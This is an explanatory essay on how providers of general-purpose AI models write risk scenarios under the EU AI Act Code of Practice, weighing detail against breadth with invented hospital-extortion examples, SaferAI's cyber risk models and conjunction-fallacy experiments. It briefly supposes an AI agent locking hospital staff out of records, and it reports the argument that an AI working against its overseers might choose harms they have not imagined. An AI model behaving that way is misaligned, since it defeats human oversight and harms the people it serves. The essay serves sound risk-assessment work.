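# Detail versus breadth in AI risk scenarios, and the risk of failures of imagination

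## What is a systemic risk scenario, and what do detail and breadth mean?

A risk scenario describes a course of events that ends in harm. Engineers and military planners have long written scenarios to think about accidents and attacks that have not happened yet, and companies that build powerful AI models now write them too. An AI scenario starts with something a model does, or something a person does with it. For example, a novice might make a weapon with a model's help, or a model might evade the people who supervise it. Scenario writers have to decide how much detail to give each scenario and how many different ones to cover.

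European Union law affects both choices. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", in practice the companies behind the most capable models. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of such models. It significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread through the many businesses that build on a model.

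Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code. Its safety part is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Providers may also show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out. The Commission draws on the Code even when it assesses those other ways, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*.

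The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

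Scenarios come early in the Code's procedure, and most of what follows depends on them. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory (a company that has signed the Code) first works out which systemic risks its model poses. Part of this is an open search. The company compiles a list of candidate risks from five broad types, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights, then examines their nature and sources and keeps the ones that qualify as systemic. The other part is fixed. Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory must take up, whatever its own search turns up:

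- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

Measure 2.2 then calls for scenarios for each risk on the resulting list.

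The company then analyses the risk. Under Measure 3.2 it runs model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. These must include open-ended testing, in which examiners probe the model without a fixed list of expected results, to find behaviour that nobody predicted. Under Measure 3.3 it models the risk by specifying the pathways that could lead to the harm, and this modelling must build on the scenarios from Measure 2.2. Finally, under Measure 3.4, it estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a probability distribution. The steps may overlap, and a company may have to repeat some of them.

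Scenarios also matter in two places in the Code's appendices. One is elicitation, the Code's term for testers' efforts to draw out a model's abilities. Testers must at least match the elicitation skill of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". If the scenarios include only unskilled amateurs, testers only have to draw out what those amateurs could get from the model.

The level of detail in scenarios also matters for an exemption. A company need not bring in independent external evaluators for a given risk if it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one with regard to that risk. One condition is that the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. Vaguer scenarios make this condition easier to satisfy, since a vague enough sentence fits almost any two models. The new model must also score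 no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, but these conditions only help with differences that a benchmark measures or that somebody at the company has noticed.

### What counts as "appropriate"?

In a single sentence, Measure 2.2 commits Signatories to developing "appropriate" scenarios, "including regarding the number and level of detail", for each risk they have identified. The glossary adds little. It defines a systemic risk scenario as one in which a systemic risk from a model "might materialise", which is close to circular, and "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

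The drafters set exact figures elsewhere in the Code. For each relevant evaluation, a company must hand over at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Measure 2.2 has no such figure and no example of a good scenario.

Official guidance on the point is hard to find as of early December 2026, if there is any. The AI Office and the signatories do discuss how to carry out particular measures. *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, covers their meeting of 17 July 2026. The safety topics were the monitoring of models after release and clauses that let a company relax its limits when a competitor deploys something unsafe, and the summary does not mention scenarios. In October the European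 Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a full legal interpretation, with a checklist, of one part of the chapter, Commitment 8, on who inside a company answers for risk. It works from the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule, and takes account of proportionality. An official reading of Measure 2.2 might do the same.

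The same approach gives a rough answer for scenarios. Companies identify risks so that they can analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable, which means a set of scenarios is appropriate if it is good enough for that analysis and decision. The word "necessary" in the glossary also means that a company need not write scenarios that would add nothing to the analysis or the decision. This standard is sensible, but it does not tell a company whether it needs three scenarios or thirty, and for now the company decides.

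Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.3 lists what the report must cover on risk assessment. The list includes the results of the risk modelling, the risk estimates, the evaluation results and the company's assumptions about how people would use the model, but not the scenarios themselves.

The scenarios arguably belong in the report anyway. The report must describe the results of risk identification, scenario writing is one of the two elements of identification, and under the glossary any list that follows the word "including" is a minimum. A company could reply that the drafters named the modelling results and not the scenarios, and that the modelling results are enough. The Office can also request records of the key decisions in a signatory's risk assessment, which signatories must keep. But a regulator who sees only the modelling results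 will learn little about the pathways the company considered and dropped, or never considered.

GovAI found that providers also have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risk. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare the results.

### One scenario at three levels of detail

The level of detail is how far a scenario specifies the actors, steps, conditions and amounts. Some authors call it granularity. An invented case shows the difference it makes. Here it is in one line:

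> Criminals use an AI model to extort a hospital.

A tester can do very little with this line. They could ask the model questions about hacking, but no answer would show whether the model poses the risk, because the line leaves out who the criminals are and what they need from the model. It is also unclear whether the risk is systemic. Extorting one hospital is a serious crime, but the Code's cyber risk concerns large-scale attacks.

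The same case as a paragraph:

> Four people with a background in fraud but no hacking experience pay for access to a widely available AI model. Over six weeks, it helps them break into a regional hospital's network and lock the patient records. The hospital diverts ambulances for six days and then pays the ransom. Within a month, the group has done the same to thirty more hospitals.

The tester now knows whom to imitate, and can recruit people with no intrusion skills, give them the model and six weeks, and watch how far they get on a practice network. The minimum for elicitation is also clearer, since the tester has to get at least as much out of the model as four determined fraudsters could. The thirty further hospitals make it plausible to call the risk systemic. But the paragraph does not show where the plan is most likely to break down, so if the volunteers fail, the tester may not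 learn why.

The third version breaks the story into a chain of steps, each with the condition it depends on.

| Step | Condition | What a tester can examine |
|---|---|---|
| The group gets the model to cooperate | The provider's safeguards do not stop users who hide their purpose | Whether the safeguards hold against such users |
| The group enters the hospital's network | The model makes up for skills the members lack | How far similar people get on a practice network, with and without the model |
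| The group locks the patient records | Nobody at the hospital notices in time | Whether the model can sustain a long task in a simulated network, and whether the provider's monitoring would flag it |
| The hospital diverts ambulances for six days | Staff cannot restore the records quickly | Nothing in the model; the evidence comes from hospitals and past incidents |
| The hospital pays | Managers expect paying to be faster than rebuilding | Nothing in the model; the evidence comes from earlier extortion cases |
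| The group repeats the attack on thirty hospitals in a month | The model does most of the work, so four people are enough | How many hours of human effort each attempt takes |

This is at least the beginning of what the Code means by risk modelling. The causal steps make up the pathway, which becomes a risk model once an assessor attaches a probability to each step and a size to the harm. The chain also separates questions about the AI model from questions about hospitals, which model testing can't answer, and gives the provider several places to intervene. For instance, if the group needs forty hours of skilled human work per hospital, the last step fails, and the risk is much smaller even if every other step succeeds.

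The table still describes only one scenario. The six weeks and the thirty hospitals are invented, and writing them down adds no evidence for them.

### Number is not breadth

Breadth is how much of the range of possible harmful pathways a set of scenarios covers. It differs from the number of scenarios, which is the term Measure 2.2 uses. Suppose a company writes ten versions of the hospital case, changing the hospital's country and slightly varying the size of the group. All ten follow the same six steps, so they share one pathway, and the set is hardly broader than the single case. A scenario in which a group extorts a water company through the same six steps would also add almost no breadth.

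Compare three other ways in which a hospital could come to grief:

- The group never enters the network at all. It uses the model to forge convincing patient records, claims to have stolen them and demands money.
- The group attacks a billing company that serves two hundred hospitals, so that one intrusion does the work of many.
- There are no criminals. An AI agent that the hospital itself has installed, with access to the records, locks staff out while pursuing some task.

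Each is only a line or two long, but together they extend the range far more than the ten versions do. The tests in the table would miss most of what they add. None of the tests covers forgery, and the safeguards in the first row are meant for users with bad intentions, unlike the hospital's staff. The case without criminals looks more like loss of control than cyber offence, so a team that writes scenarios one risk at a time could easily leave it to someone else.

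A set of scenarios can in principle be both detailed and broad, but the same few experts have to do the work in limited time. If they spend a week refining the chain for one hospital, they have one week less to look for other pathways.

### Two ways to get it wrong

A company can err by writing scenarios too vague to test, like the one-line version above, or by writing so few, or such similar ones, that real pathways go unexamined. The 9/11 Commission used the phrase "failure of imagination" for not working through a possible attack in time to act on it, which has elements of both errors.

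Testers notice vagueness as soon as they try to design a test, but nothing similar alerts them to a missing pathway. Many people therefore worry that vivid, detailed scenarios make missing pathways more likely, and they usually explain this worry with one of two ideas from psychology.

Availability is the tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come to mind easily. A team that has read about hospital extortion all month will think of hospitals first, and may rate that risk above one that has never been in the news. The Code could encourage this tendency, since signatories draw on past incidents and near misses when they list risks. It partly counters this by also asking them to extrapolate from current trends in how models develop and spread.

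Anchoring, in the strict sense, is the pull of a starting number on an estimate. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Strict anchoring is a plausible problem for Measure 3.4, where someone has to propose the first probability.

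People also use "anchoring" loosely to mean fixating on the first case they met, and this is the sense that matters for breadth. An assessor who reads the hospital scenario and then writes four more about hospitals has not adjusted too little from a starting number, because there was no number. The wheel-of-fortune experiment is therefore not evidence that detailed scenarios narrow people's search. They may well do so, but testing this requires studies that show people an example or a list and then measure what they fail to think of.

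## What does more detail buy, and what does another scenario buy?

Even if detailed scenarios narrow people's search, a company could accept some narrowing for the benefits of detail. The plainest benefit is that an assessor can calculate the risk. Take the gang that extorts hospitals with an AI model's help, and reduce its attack to three steps: getting into the network, locking the patient records before anyone notices, and getting the hospital to pay. Suppose that, without AI, such gangs make 20 attempts a year. The steps succeed with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, and a successful attack costs 3 million euros. These numbers are invented.

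An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Twenty attempts a year bring two successes and 6 million euros of damage. If AI raises the middle probability from 0.4 to 0.6, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.15, and the annual damage rises to 9 million. The extra 3 million comes entirely from the gang's better chance of locking the records unnoticed, so that is the step to test.

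The middle step stands out only because of an assumption about where AI helps. The total is a product, so raising any factor by half raises the total by half. The number of attempts matters as much as the gangs' skill, and it has no ceiling. If AI let the gangs work faster, so that they made 40 attempts instead of 20, the damage would double to 12 million.

### Six steps to an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for making such estimates, using real evidence where it exists. The team wrote it for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Largely the same team then applied the method to cyber-attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

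The method starts by choosing scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The team classed attackers on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top operations of the most capable states. Combining these levels with the US government's sixteen critical sectors and seven types of attack gives 560 combinations. The team dropped the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists sabotaging infrastructure, and the near-duplicates. It chose nine scenarios in which AI would plausibly make a difference, favouring attacks that have been common in the past.

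The nine scenarios are less than 2% of the 560 combinations. They surely account for much more than 2% of the risk, since many of the other combinations are rare or absurd, but nobody knows how much more. The nine also cover only about seven pathways, because two pairs each share one. In one pair, the same ransomware attack hits a small firm and then a large one, and in the other, the same kind of sabotage hits a small and a large facility. The team paired them on purpose, to see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets.

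The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. The team broke down the chance of success in the most detail, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. A scenario includes only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and the model multiplies their probabilities, as in the hospital example. If attackers can try several ways of carrying out a tactic, only one needs to succeed.

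The third is the baseline, an estimate of every factor without AI. The team built it mostly from incident data and security firms' reports, much of it from before criminals used AI widely, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test these reviews, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he did not simply accept the numbers he was given, but the test covered only one reviewer and three errors.

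Nobody can directly observe how much a new AI model would help criminals, so the fourth step is to pick indicators that stand in for this. The team used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. From two dozen cyber benchmarks, they kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, which at least two of the nine scenarios depend on, so the experts had to extrapolate.

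In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmarks to the risk. They consider a hypothetical AI model that can solve benchmark tasks only up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each factor for attackers who have it. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. Then they discuss the results and estimate again. The scenario of ransomware against small firms had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted.

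Finally, a computer simulates the whole chain many times. On each run it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies them together. The result is a spread of possible yearly damage instead of a single figure.

### What the cyber models showed

The estimated damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI models of October 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. All four factors contributed, and none was the main factor in every scenario. Among the 14 tactics, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code, and the final damaging act, such as encrypting files. The team rightly advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, since nobody has been able to check them against real damage.

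A comparison within the study gives a better idea of what the detail was useful for. Human estimates for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the humans predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

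Because the scenario was broken into pieces, anyone can see where the two groups disagreed, whereas two overall estimates this far apart would give people little to discuss. The simulated experts' probabilities for the individual steps were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Some of this is expected, since a probability can't exceed 1 and a number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the team had put most of its detail into the steps and much less into the quantities, where the two groups disagreed.

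### Where splitting stops helping

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that detail has drawbacks, one of which is that splitting a step can leave out pathways. Suppose an expert judges that the hospital gang gets into the network in half of its attempts. Her estimate covers fake emails, unpatched software, bought passwords, perhaps a bribed employee, and some allowance for tricks she could not name. A modeller then splits the step into fake emails, which work with probability 0.3, and unpatched software, with 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The more detailed model omits everything else the expert had in mind, and for that reason alone the estimate of yearly damage falls from 6 million euros to about 5.3 million.

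The standard engineering remedy for this is a "leak" term, an extra probability for causes the diagram leaves out. In the hospital example, a leak of about 0.11 would bring the step back up to 0.5. The SaferAI team acknowledged that it had not included every path to success but set the leak to zero for simplicity, which is understandable in a first attempt. As a result, unlisted paths within a scenario count as impossible, as do unlisted scenarios.

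Narrow questions can also lead experts to imagine different attacks. One might picture a patient intruder with a bought password and think the intruder is likely to stay unnoticed. Another might picture a fast attack with no attempt to hide and think a quick payment is likely. Multiplying their estimates may give a probability that doesn't correspond to any attack someone could carry out. If each expert instead estimates the overall outcome, at least they are all estimating the same thing.

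Detail also takes expert time. One risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and the field in question, and there are few of them, so humans estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. The team found that scenarios needed a lot of detail before anybody could estimate them credibly, so it had to "sacrifice some breadth for depth".

The team's rule for when to stop splitting seems sensible. The team keeps splitting until an expert can estimate each step and each distinct way AI helps has its own step. It stops when choosing the parts would add more error than having the expert estimate the whole at once, which typically happens when there is data on how often something succeeds but not on how. The methods of state hackers are often unknown, so the team mostly kept to broad tactics for them. Under this rule, the right level of detail depends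 on the evidence and can differ between steps.

### Thin data and hidden connections

Other experts doubt that the data can support even this much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray is one of its lead authors, so its criticism is not hostile. Participants doubted whether more complex models are justified while evidence is sparse and often biased, and the paper warns that fine detail can create "a false sense of accuracy".

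In the hospital example, if each of the three probabilities could be off by 0.2 in either direction, the yearly damage could be anything from about 1 million to nearly 18 million euros. The figure of 6 million looks precise only because it comes from multiplying three round numbers. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are unrelated, since they will often partly cancel, but much more plausible if the errors tend to go the same way, for example because everyone has underrated the same AI model.

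Connections between factors become a bigger problem as a scenario gets more detailed, because a model with *n* parameters has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated. Five parameters make 10 pairs, and ten, the number of factors in the ransomware scenario, make 45. Most current risk models treat the parameters as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection.

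Suppose an assessor fills in 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 as averages over all hospitals, but half of the attempts hit badly defended hospitals and half hit well-defended ones. The steps succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 at the badly defended hospitals, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 at the well-defended ones. The averages are right, but the chance that all three steps succeed is 0.226 instead of 0.1, because a gang that gets into a badly defended hospital will probably manage the other steps too. The yearly damage is then 13.6 million euros, more than twice the estimate.

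The SaferAI team guards against this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one has succeeded. The correct answers here would be 0.5, 0.58 and 0.78. This works if experts can make the adjustment in their heads, which is hard. The team also left out some connections, such as the likelihood that more criminals will try once their chances of success improve. With a coarser model, there are fewer connections to get wrong.

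### Is a short list a lower bound?

The workshop's findings on breadth are, if anything, more worrying. The range of possible AI risks is so large that every modelling effort picks a few scenarios, and participants concluded that many current methods may in effect yield lower bounds on the risk. There is no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, which has good catalogues, coverage is partial. The other risks that the EU Code names have no catalogue of steps comparable to ATT&CK, and loss of control has no historical cases to start from.

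A total over a few scenarios is a lower bound on the full risk only if the estimates for those scenarios are about right. Leaving out the other scenarios lowers the total, but an assessor may also have overestimated the risk from the ones it includes. If the experts' estimate for ransomware is ten times too high, the total may well exceed the true risk from all cyber-attacks together.

Whether a lower bound is good enough depends on the decision. If a company wants to know which safeguard to build first, a partial and imprecise estimate can be enough, since two models with wildly different damage estimates may still rank the safeguards in the same order. If the company is deciding whether a risk is acceptable, a sound lower bound settles the question only when it exceeds the company's limit. When it is under the limit, the omitted scenarios might still push the total over it. For this purpose,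 Jackson and colleagues want worst-case or upper-bound figures, which a short list of scenarios cannot provide.

Murray and colleagues also grant that their selection favours attacks that have been common in the past, and could miss new ones such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-driven computer worm. They argue that their models cover only the next twelve months, and that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over such a short period. That may well be true for ordinary cybercrime, but the argument is weaker for rare, very large harms, where one unprecedented event could do more harm than years of common attacks.

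Many companies do not yet face this trade-off. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, concluded from a literature review that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

### Events that nobody has imagined

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical model of what a new scenario is worth. It starts from an exercise in terrorism insurance, in which a US government programme describes a hypothetical attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them. One description has a car bomb scattering radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the southwest. An insurer needs the street corner to look up which buildings and workers it covers. The exercise is mainly about losses, and Carpenter and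 colleagues want to extend it to AI and estimate probabilities too.

Catastrophic events fall into three groups: those people have observed, those people have imagined but that have not happened, and those nobody has imagined. The total risk is the sum of all three. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. A separate group of experienced underwriters then estimates how often the event would happen (λ) and how much it would cost on average when it did (ξ). The product of the two is the expected loss per year, which the organisers add to the running total before they commission the next scenario.

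Their first result, Lemma 1, concerns an analyst who relies on past events and never writes scenarios. Such an analyst may still think of an imagined event by chance, with probability π. On average, their estimate differs from the scenario writers' estimate by

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

for each imagined event, added up over all of them. Since π is at most 1, the result is zero or negative: the analyst who doesn't speculate underestimates the risk. In the hospital world, suppose a successful attack on a billing company that serves two hundred hospitals would happen once every two years and cost 12 million euros. Its expected loss is 6 million a year. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of it will, on average, be 4.5 million too low.

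Underwriters can't check their price for an imagined event, so Carpenter and colleagues add a random error to each estimate of the loss. Adding events to the narrative makes this error smaller, but also makes the narrative more expensive to write. Given a one-line version of the billing company attack, three underwriters might put the loss at 2, 6 and 28 million. Given a detailed version, they might say 10, 12 and 14 million. The average is 12 million both times, but the second set is much less scattered. In Corollary 2, the benefit of a more detailed narrative appears only in the term for the variance, which measures how widely the estimates spread, while a new scenario also changes the average.

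In this model, a company that only adds detail gets a more precise estimate of a total that is still too low. This is an elegant way to put the difference, but it is unclear how much of it is a discovery.

### How far to trust the model

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero at every level of detail, so adding detail in their model cannot correct a bias. Their formula for how the error shrinks is also only a sketch, since it would make the variance negative for a long enough narrative. Real people may well underrate a one-line scenario because they can't see how it would work, in which case detail would correct a bias. They may also overrate a vivid scenario, in which case detail would create a bias. Only experiments on people's judgements can decide between these possibilities.

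Lemma 1 is better supported, since leaving out a real risk does make a total too small. But it compares two analysts with each other, not with the truth. The analyst who writes scenarios also underestimates the total, by the whole of the unimagined part, which the model assumes neither analyst can know. The lemma doesn't apply to every new scenario either. It adds up the expected losses of separate pathways, so a tenth version of the hospital attack would add nothing or count the same loss twice.

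Carpenter and colleagues list several other weaknesses in their model. They treat rounds of scenario writing as independent, although people who have worked on the same category for months may lose the variety of viewpoints that made them useful. Writers may favour events that resemble familiar ones. Real catastrophes may also come in clusters, for instance after attackers discover a new technique, but in the model they arrive at random. Clustering is a less serious problem than it sounds, because expected losses add up even when events are connected. It mainly makes very bad years more likely.

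Writing a scenario may reduce risk by less than Lemma 1 implies when opponents can adapt. The paper notes that an AI system working against its overseers might prefer harmful actions that they have not yet imagined. Human attackers who know which cases a company has prepared for could do the same. Writing a scenario would then shift some of the risk to pathways that no scenario covers. For this reason, the paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret.

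The paper concedes in a footnote that people who speculate may underrate what remains unimagined, precisely because they know they have speculated. An analyst who has written no scenarios might naively assume that the unknown part is very large, and might come closer to the truth. The paper argues elsewhere that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios. This is true of the sum of the listed risks, but not necessarily of a team's overall judgement if the team mistakes a long list for a complete one.

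The proposal to have one group write scenarios and another estimate their odds is probably the most useful part of the paper for a company, and it does not depend on the mathematics. Someone who has spent weeks on a story has reasons to find it plausible, while an outsider can read it sceptically and give it a very low probability. The paper presents this separation as protection against exaggerated fears in particular. It only works if the estimators are calm and well informed. If they exaggerate too, a single inflated estimate can push the total over a limit, especially early on, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

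The SaferAI team achieved this separation only in part. Its researchers built the scenario and nine outside experts estimated the effect of AI for it, but the experts also worked from the researchers' baseline figures. Those are starting numbers, so they could have anchored the estimates in the strict sense.

### Two perfect scenarios or three rough ones

Suppose a risk consists of exactly five separate pathways, with expected losses of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, which add up to 100. These numbers are again invented.

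| Pathway | Expected loss | Total so far | Still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 25 | 65 | 35 |
| C | 15 | 80 | 20 |
| D | 12 | 92 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 100 | 0 |

A team that describes pathways A and B in perfect detail, and estimates both exactly, will report a total of 65. It has missed 35, and another month's work on A and B will not change that. If it instead spends a few days on a rough scenario for pathway C, the missed part falls to 20. Even a bad estimate for C can help. Any estimate between 8 and 30 would give a total between 73 and 95, which is closer to the true total of 100 than 65 is.

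The example favours breadth because it starts with two perfect estimates. Suppose the team instead puts the loss from pathway A at 10 when it should be 40. Detailed work that corrects this would add the missing 30, twice as much as the scenario for C would add. When most of the risk lies in one pathway and the first estimate of it is poor, more detail can easily be more useful than another scenario.

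Detail helps people reduce harm as well as estimate it. If the steps of pathway A reveal a safeguard that blocks half of the attacks, the expected loss falls by 20. A scenario for C prevents nothing until somebody acts on it, but without one, people are unlikely to build a safeguard specifically against C.

The overconfidence described in the footnote can also reverse the result. Suppose one team examines only A and B but adds 50 for everything it hasn't thought of, for a total of 115. Another team examines A, B and C, believes it has found everything, and reports 80. The first team's total is closer to the truth, even though its list is shorter.

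Real assessors can't use this table to decide what to analyse, because the expected losses in it are what they are trying to find out. An assessor who has written up A and B doesn't know that C comes next. The next idea might be E, which is worth 8, or a variation on A, which is worth nothing. The table also has no row for a pathway that nobody has imagined.

Most importantly, assessors don't know that the total is 100. They see only their own 65, which would look the same if the total were 70 or 1,000. In other fields, people eventually learn the missing number from experience. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and companies use the models to prevent them.

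Carpenter and colleagues derive a rule to stop writing scenarios when the expected benefit of the next round no longer exceeds its cost. A company can work out the cost from salaries and fees, but Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends heavily on what people expect from the next catastrophe that nobody has imagined yet.

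## Does detail make a scenario seem more likely than it is?

Adding a condition to a scenario can never make it more probable. If four fraudsters use an AI model to extort a hospital, then criminals have used an AI model to extort a hospital, so the vaguer description is at least as probable as the detailed one. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Adding a few details can make a scenario much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a particular hospital has a 10% chance of suffering AI-assisted extortion next year. If the criminals have no hacking experience in one in five such cases, and the hospital pays in half of those, the chance of an attack with both details is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%.

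A critic can therefore be right that any detailed scenario is very unlikely, but wrong to conclude that the risk is small. An underwriter asked how often the Atlanta car bomb from the insurance exercise will go off exactly as described should answer "practically never". It is more useful to estimate how often attacks of that kind will happen, which requires deciding which attacks count.

Psychologists have mostly studied the opposite mistake, in which people take added detail as a reason to think an event more likely.

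### The bank teller and the forecasters

The best-known experiments are in Tversky and Kahneman (1983), *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In one, 142 Canadian students read about a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which breaks the conjunction rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of a person, and the word "feminist" improves the fit.

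They tried hard to help people avoid the error. They reworded the first option to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist, and 57% of 75 people still rated the narrower description as more probable. When they asked people which option they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the worse bet. The only group in which a majority avoided the mistake was 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and 36% of them still made it.

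Knowing the subject did not help much either. They asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them, for example after a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical in that case, and partial paralysis is very unusual. On average, the doctors ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone in 91% of cases.

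The experiments closest to risk assessment used forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman tested students in April 1982 and forecasters that July, at a congress in Istanbul. Most of the forecasters were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Half of each group estimated how likely an event was, and the other half estimated how likely the same event was with a cause attached.

| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause | Average estimate, alone | Average estimate, with the cause |
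|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people in 1983 | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 115 forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983 | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 115 forecasters | US oil consumption drops by 30% in 1983 | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption drops by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% |

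The forecasters gave the more detailed diplomatic crisis more than three times the probability of the vaguer one, although the vaguer one includes it.

Other problems in the same series suggest that much of the effect comes from the causal link between details. When 115 students considered a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. People also thought it more likely that a suspected smuggler had killed an employee when the statement included a motive, that he wanted to stop the employee from talking to the police. A pathway in a risk scenario is a string of causes and motives like these, so it should also make a story feel more probable.

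Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probabilities. They noted that people tend to overestimate the probability of an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and to underestimate the probability of one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. An assessor who has worked out one attack chain in detail may therefore overestimate the probability of that chain and underestimate the overall chance that something goes wrong.

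### Which of the two estimates is wrong?

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Those who read only about the diplomatic crisis may not have thought of Poland. If so, the detailed scenario reminded the other group of a real possibility, and 0.47% may have been the better estimate. The comparison proves only that the two groups' answers cannot both be right. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that people may overestimate the probability of the detailed scenario, underestimate that of the plain statement, or both. They had also designed their problems to provoke the error, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people make it at work.

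This inconsistency harms a company's comparison of risks regardless of which estimate is wrong. If its cyber team writes six-step scenarios and its loss-of-control team writes single sentences, the cyber risks will probably look more likely, partly because they are described in more detail.

### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a written story. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season more often expected the team to be invited to a major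 end-of-season game, but their predictions of its record were no different. Asking some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely when it is easier to picture, an example of the availability heuristic.

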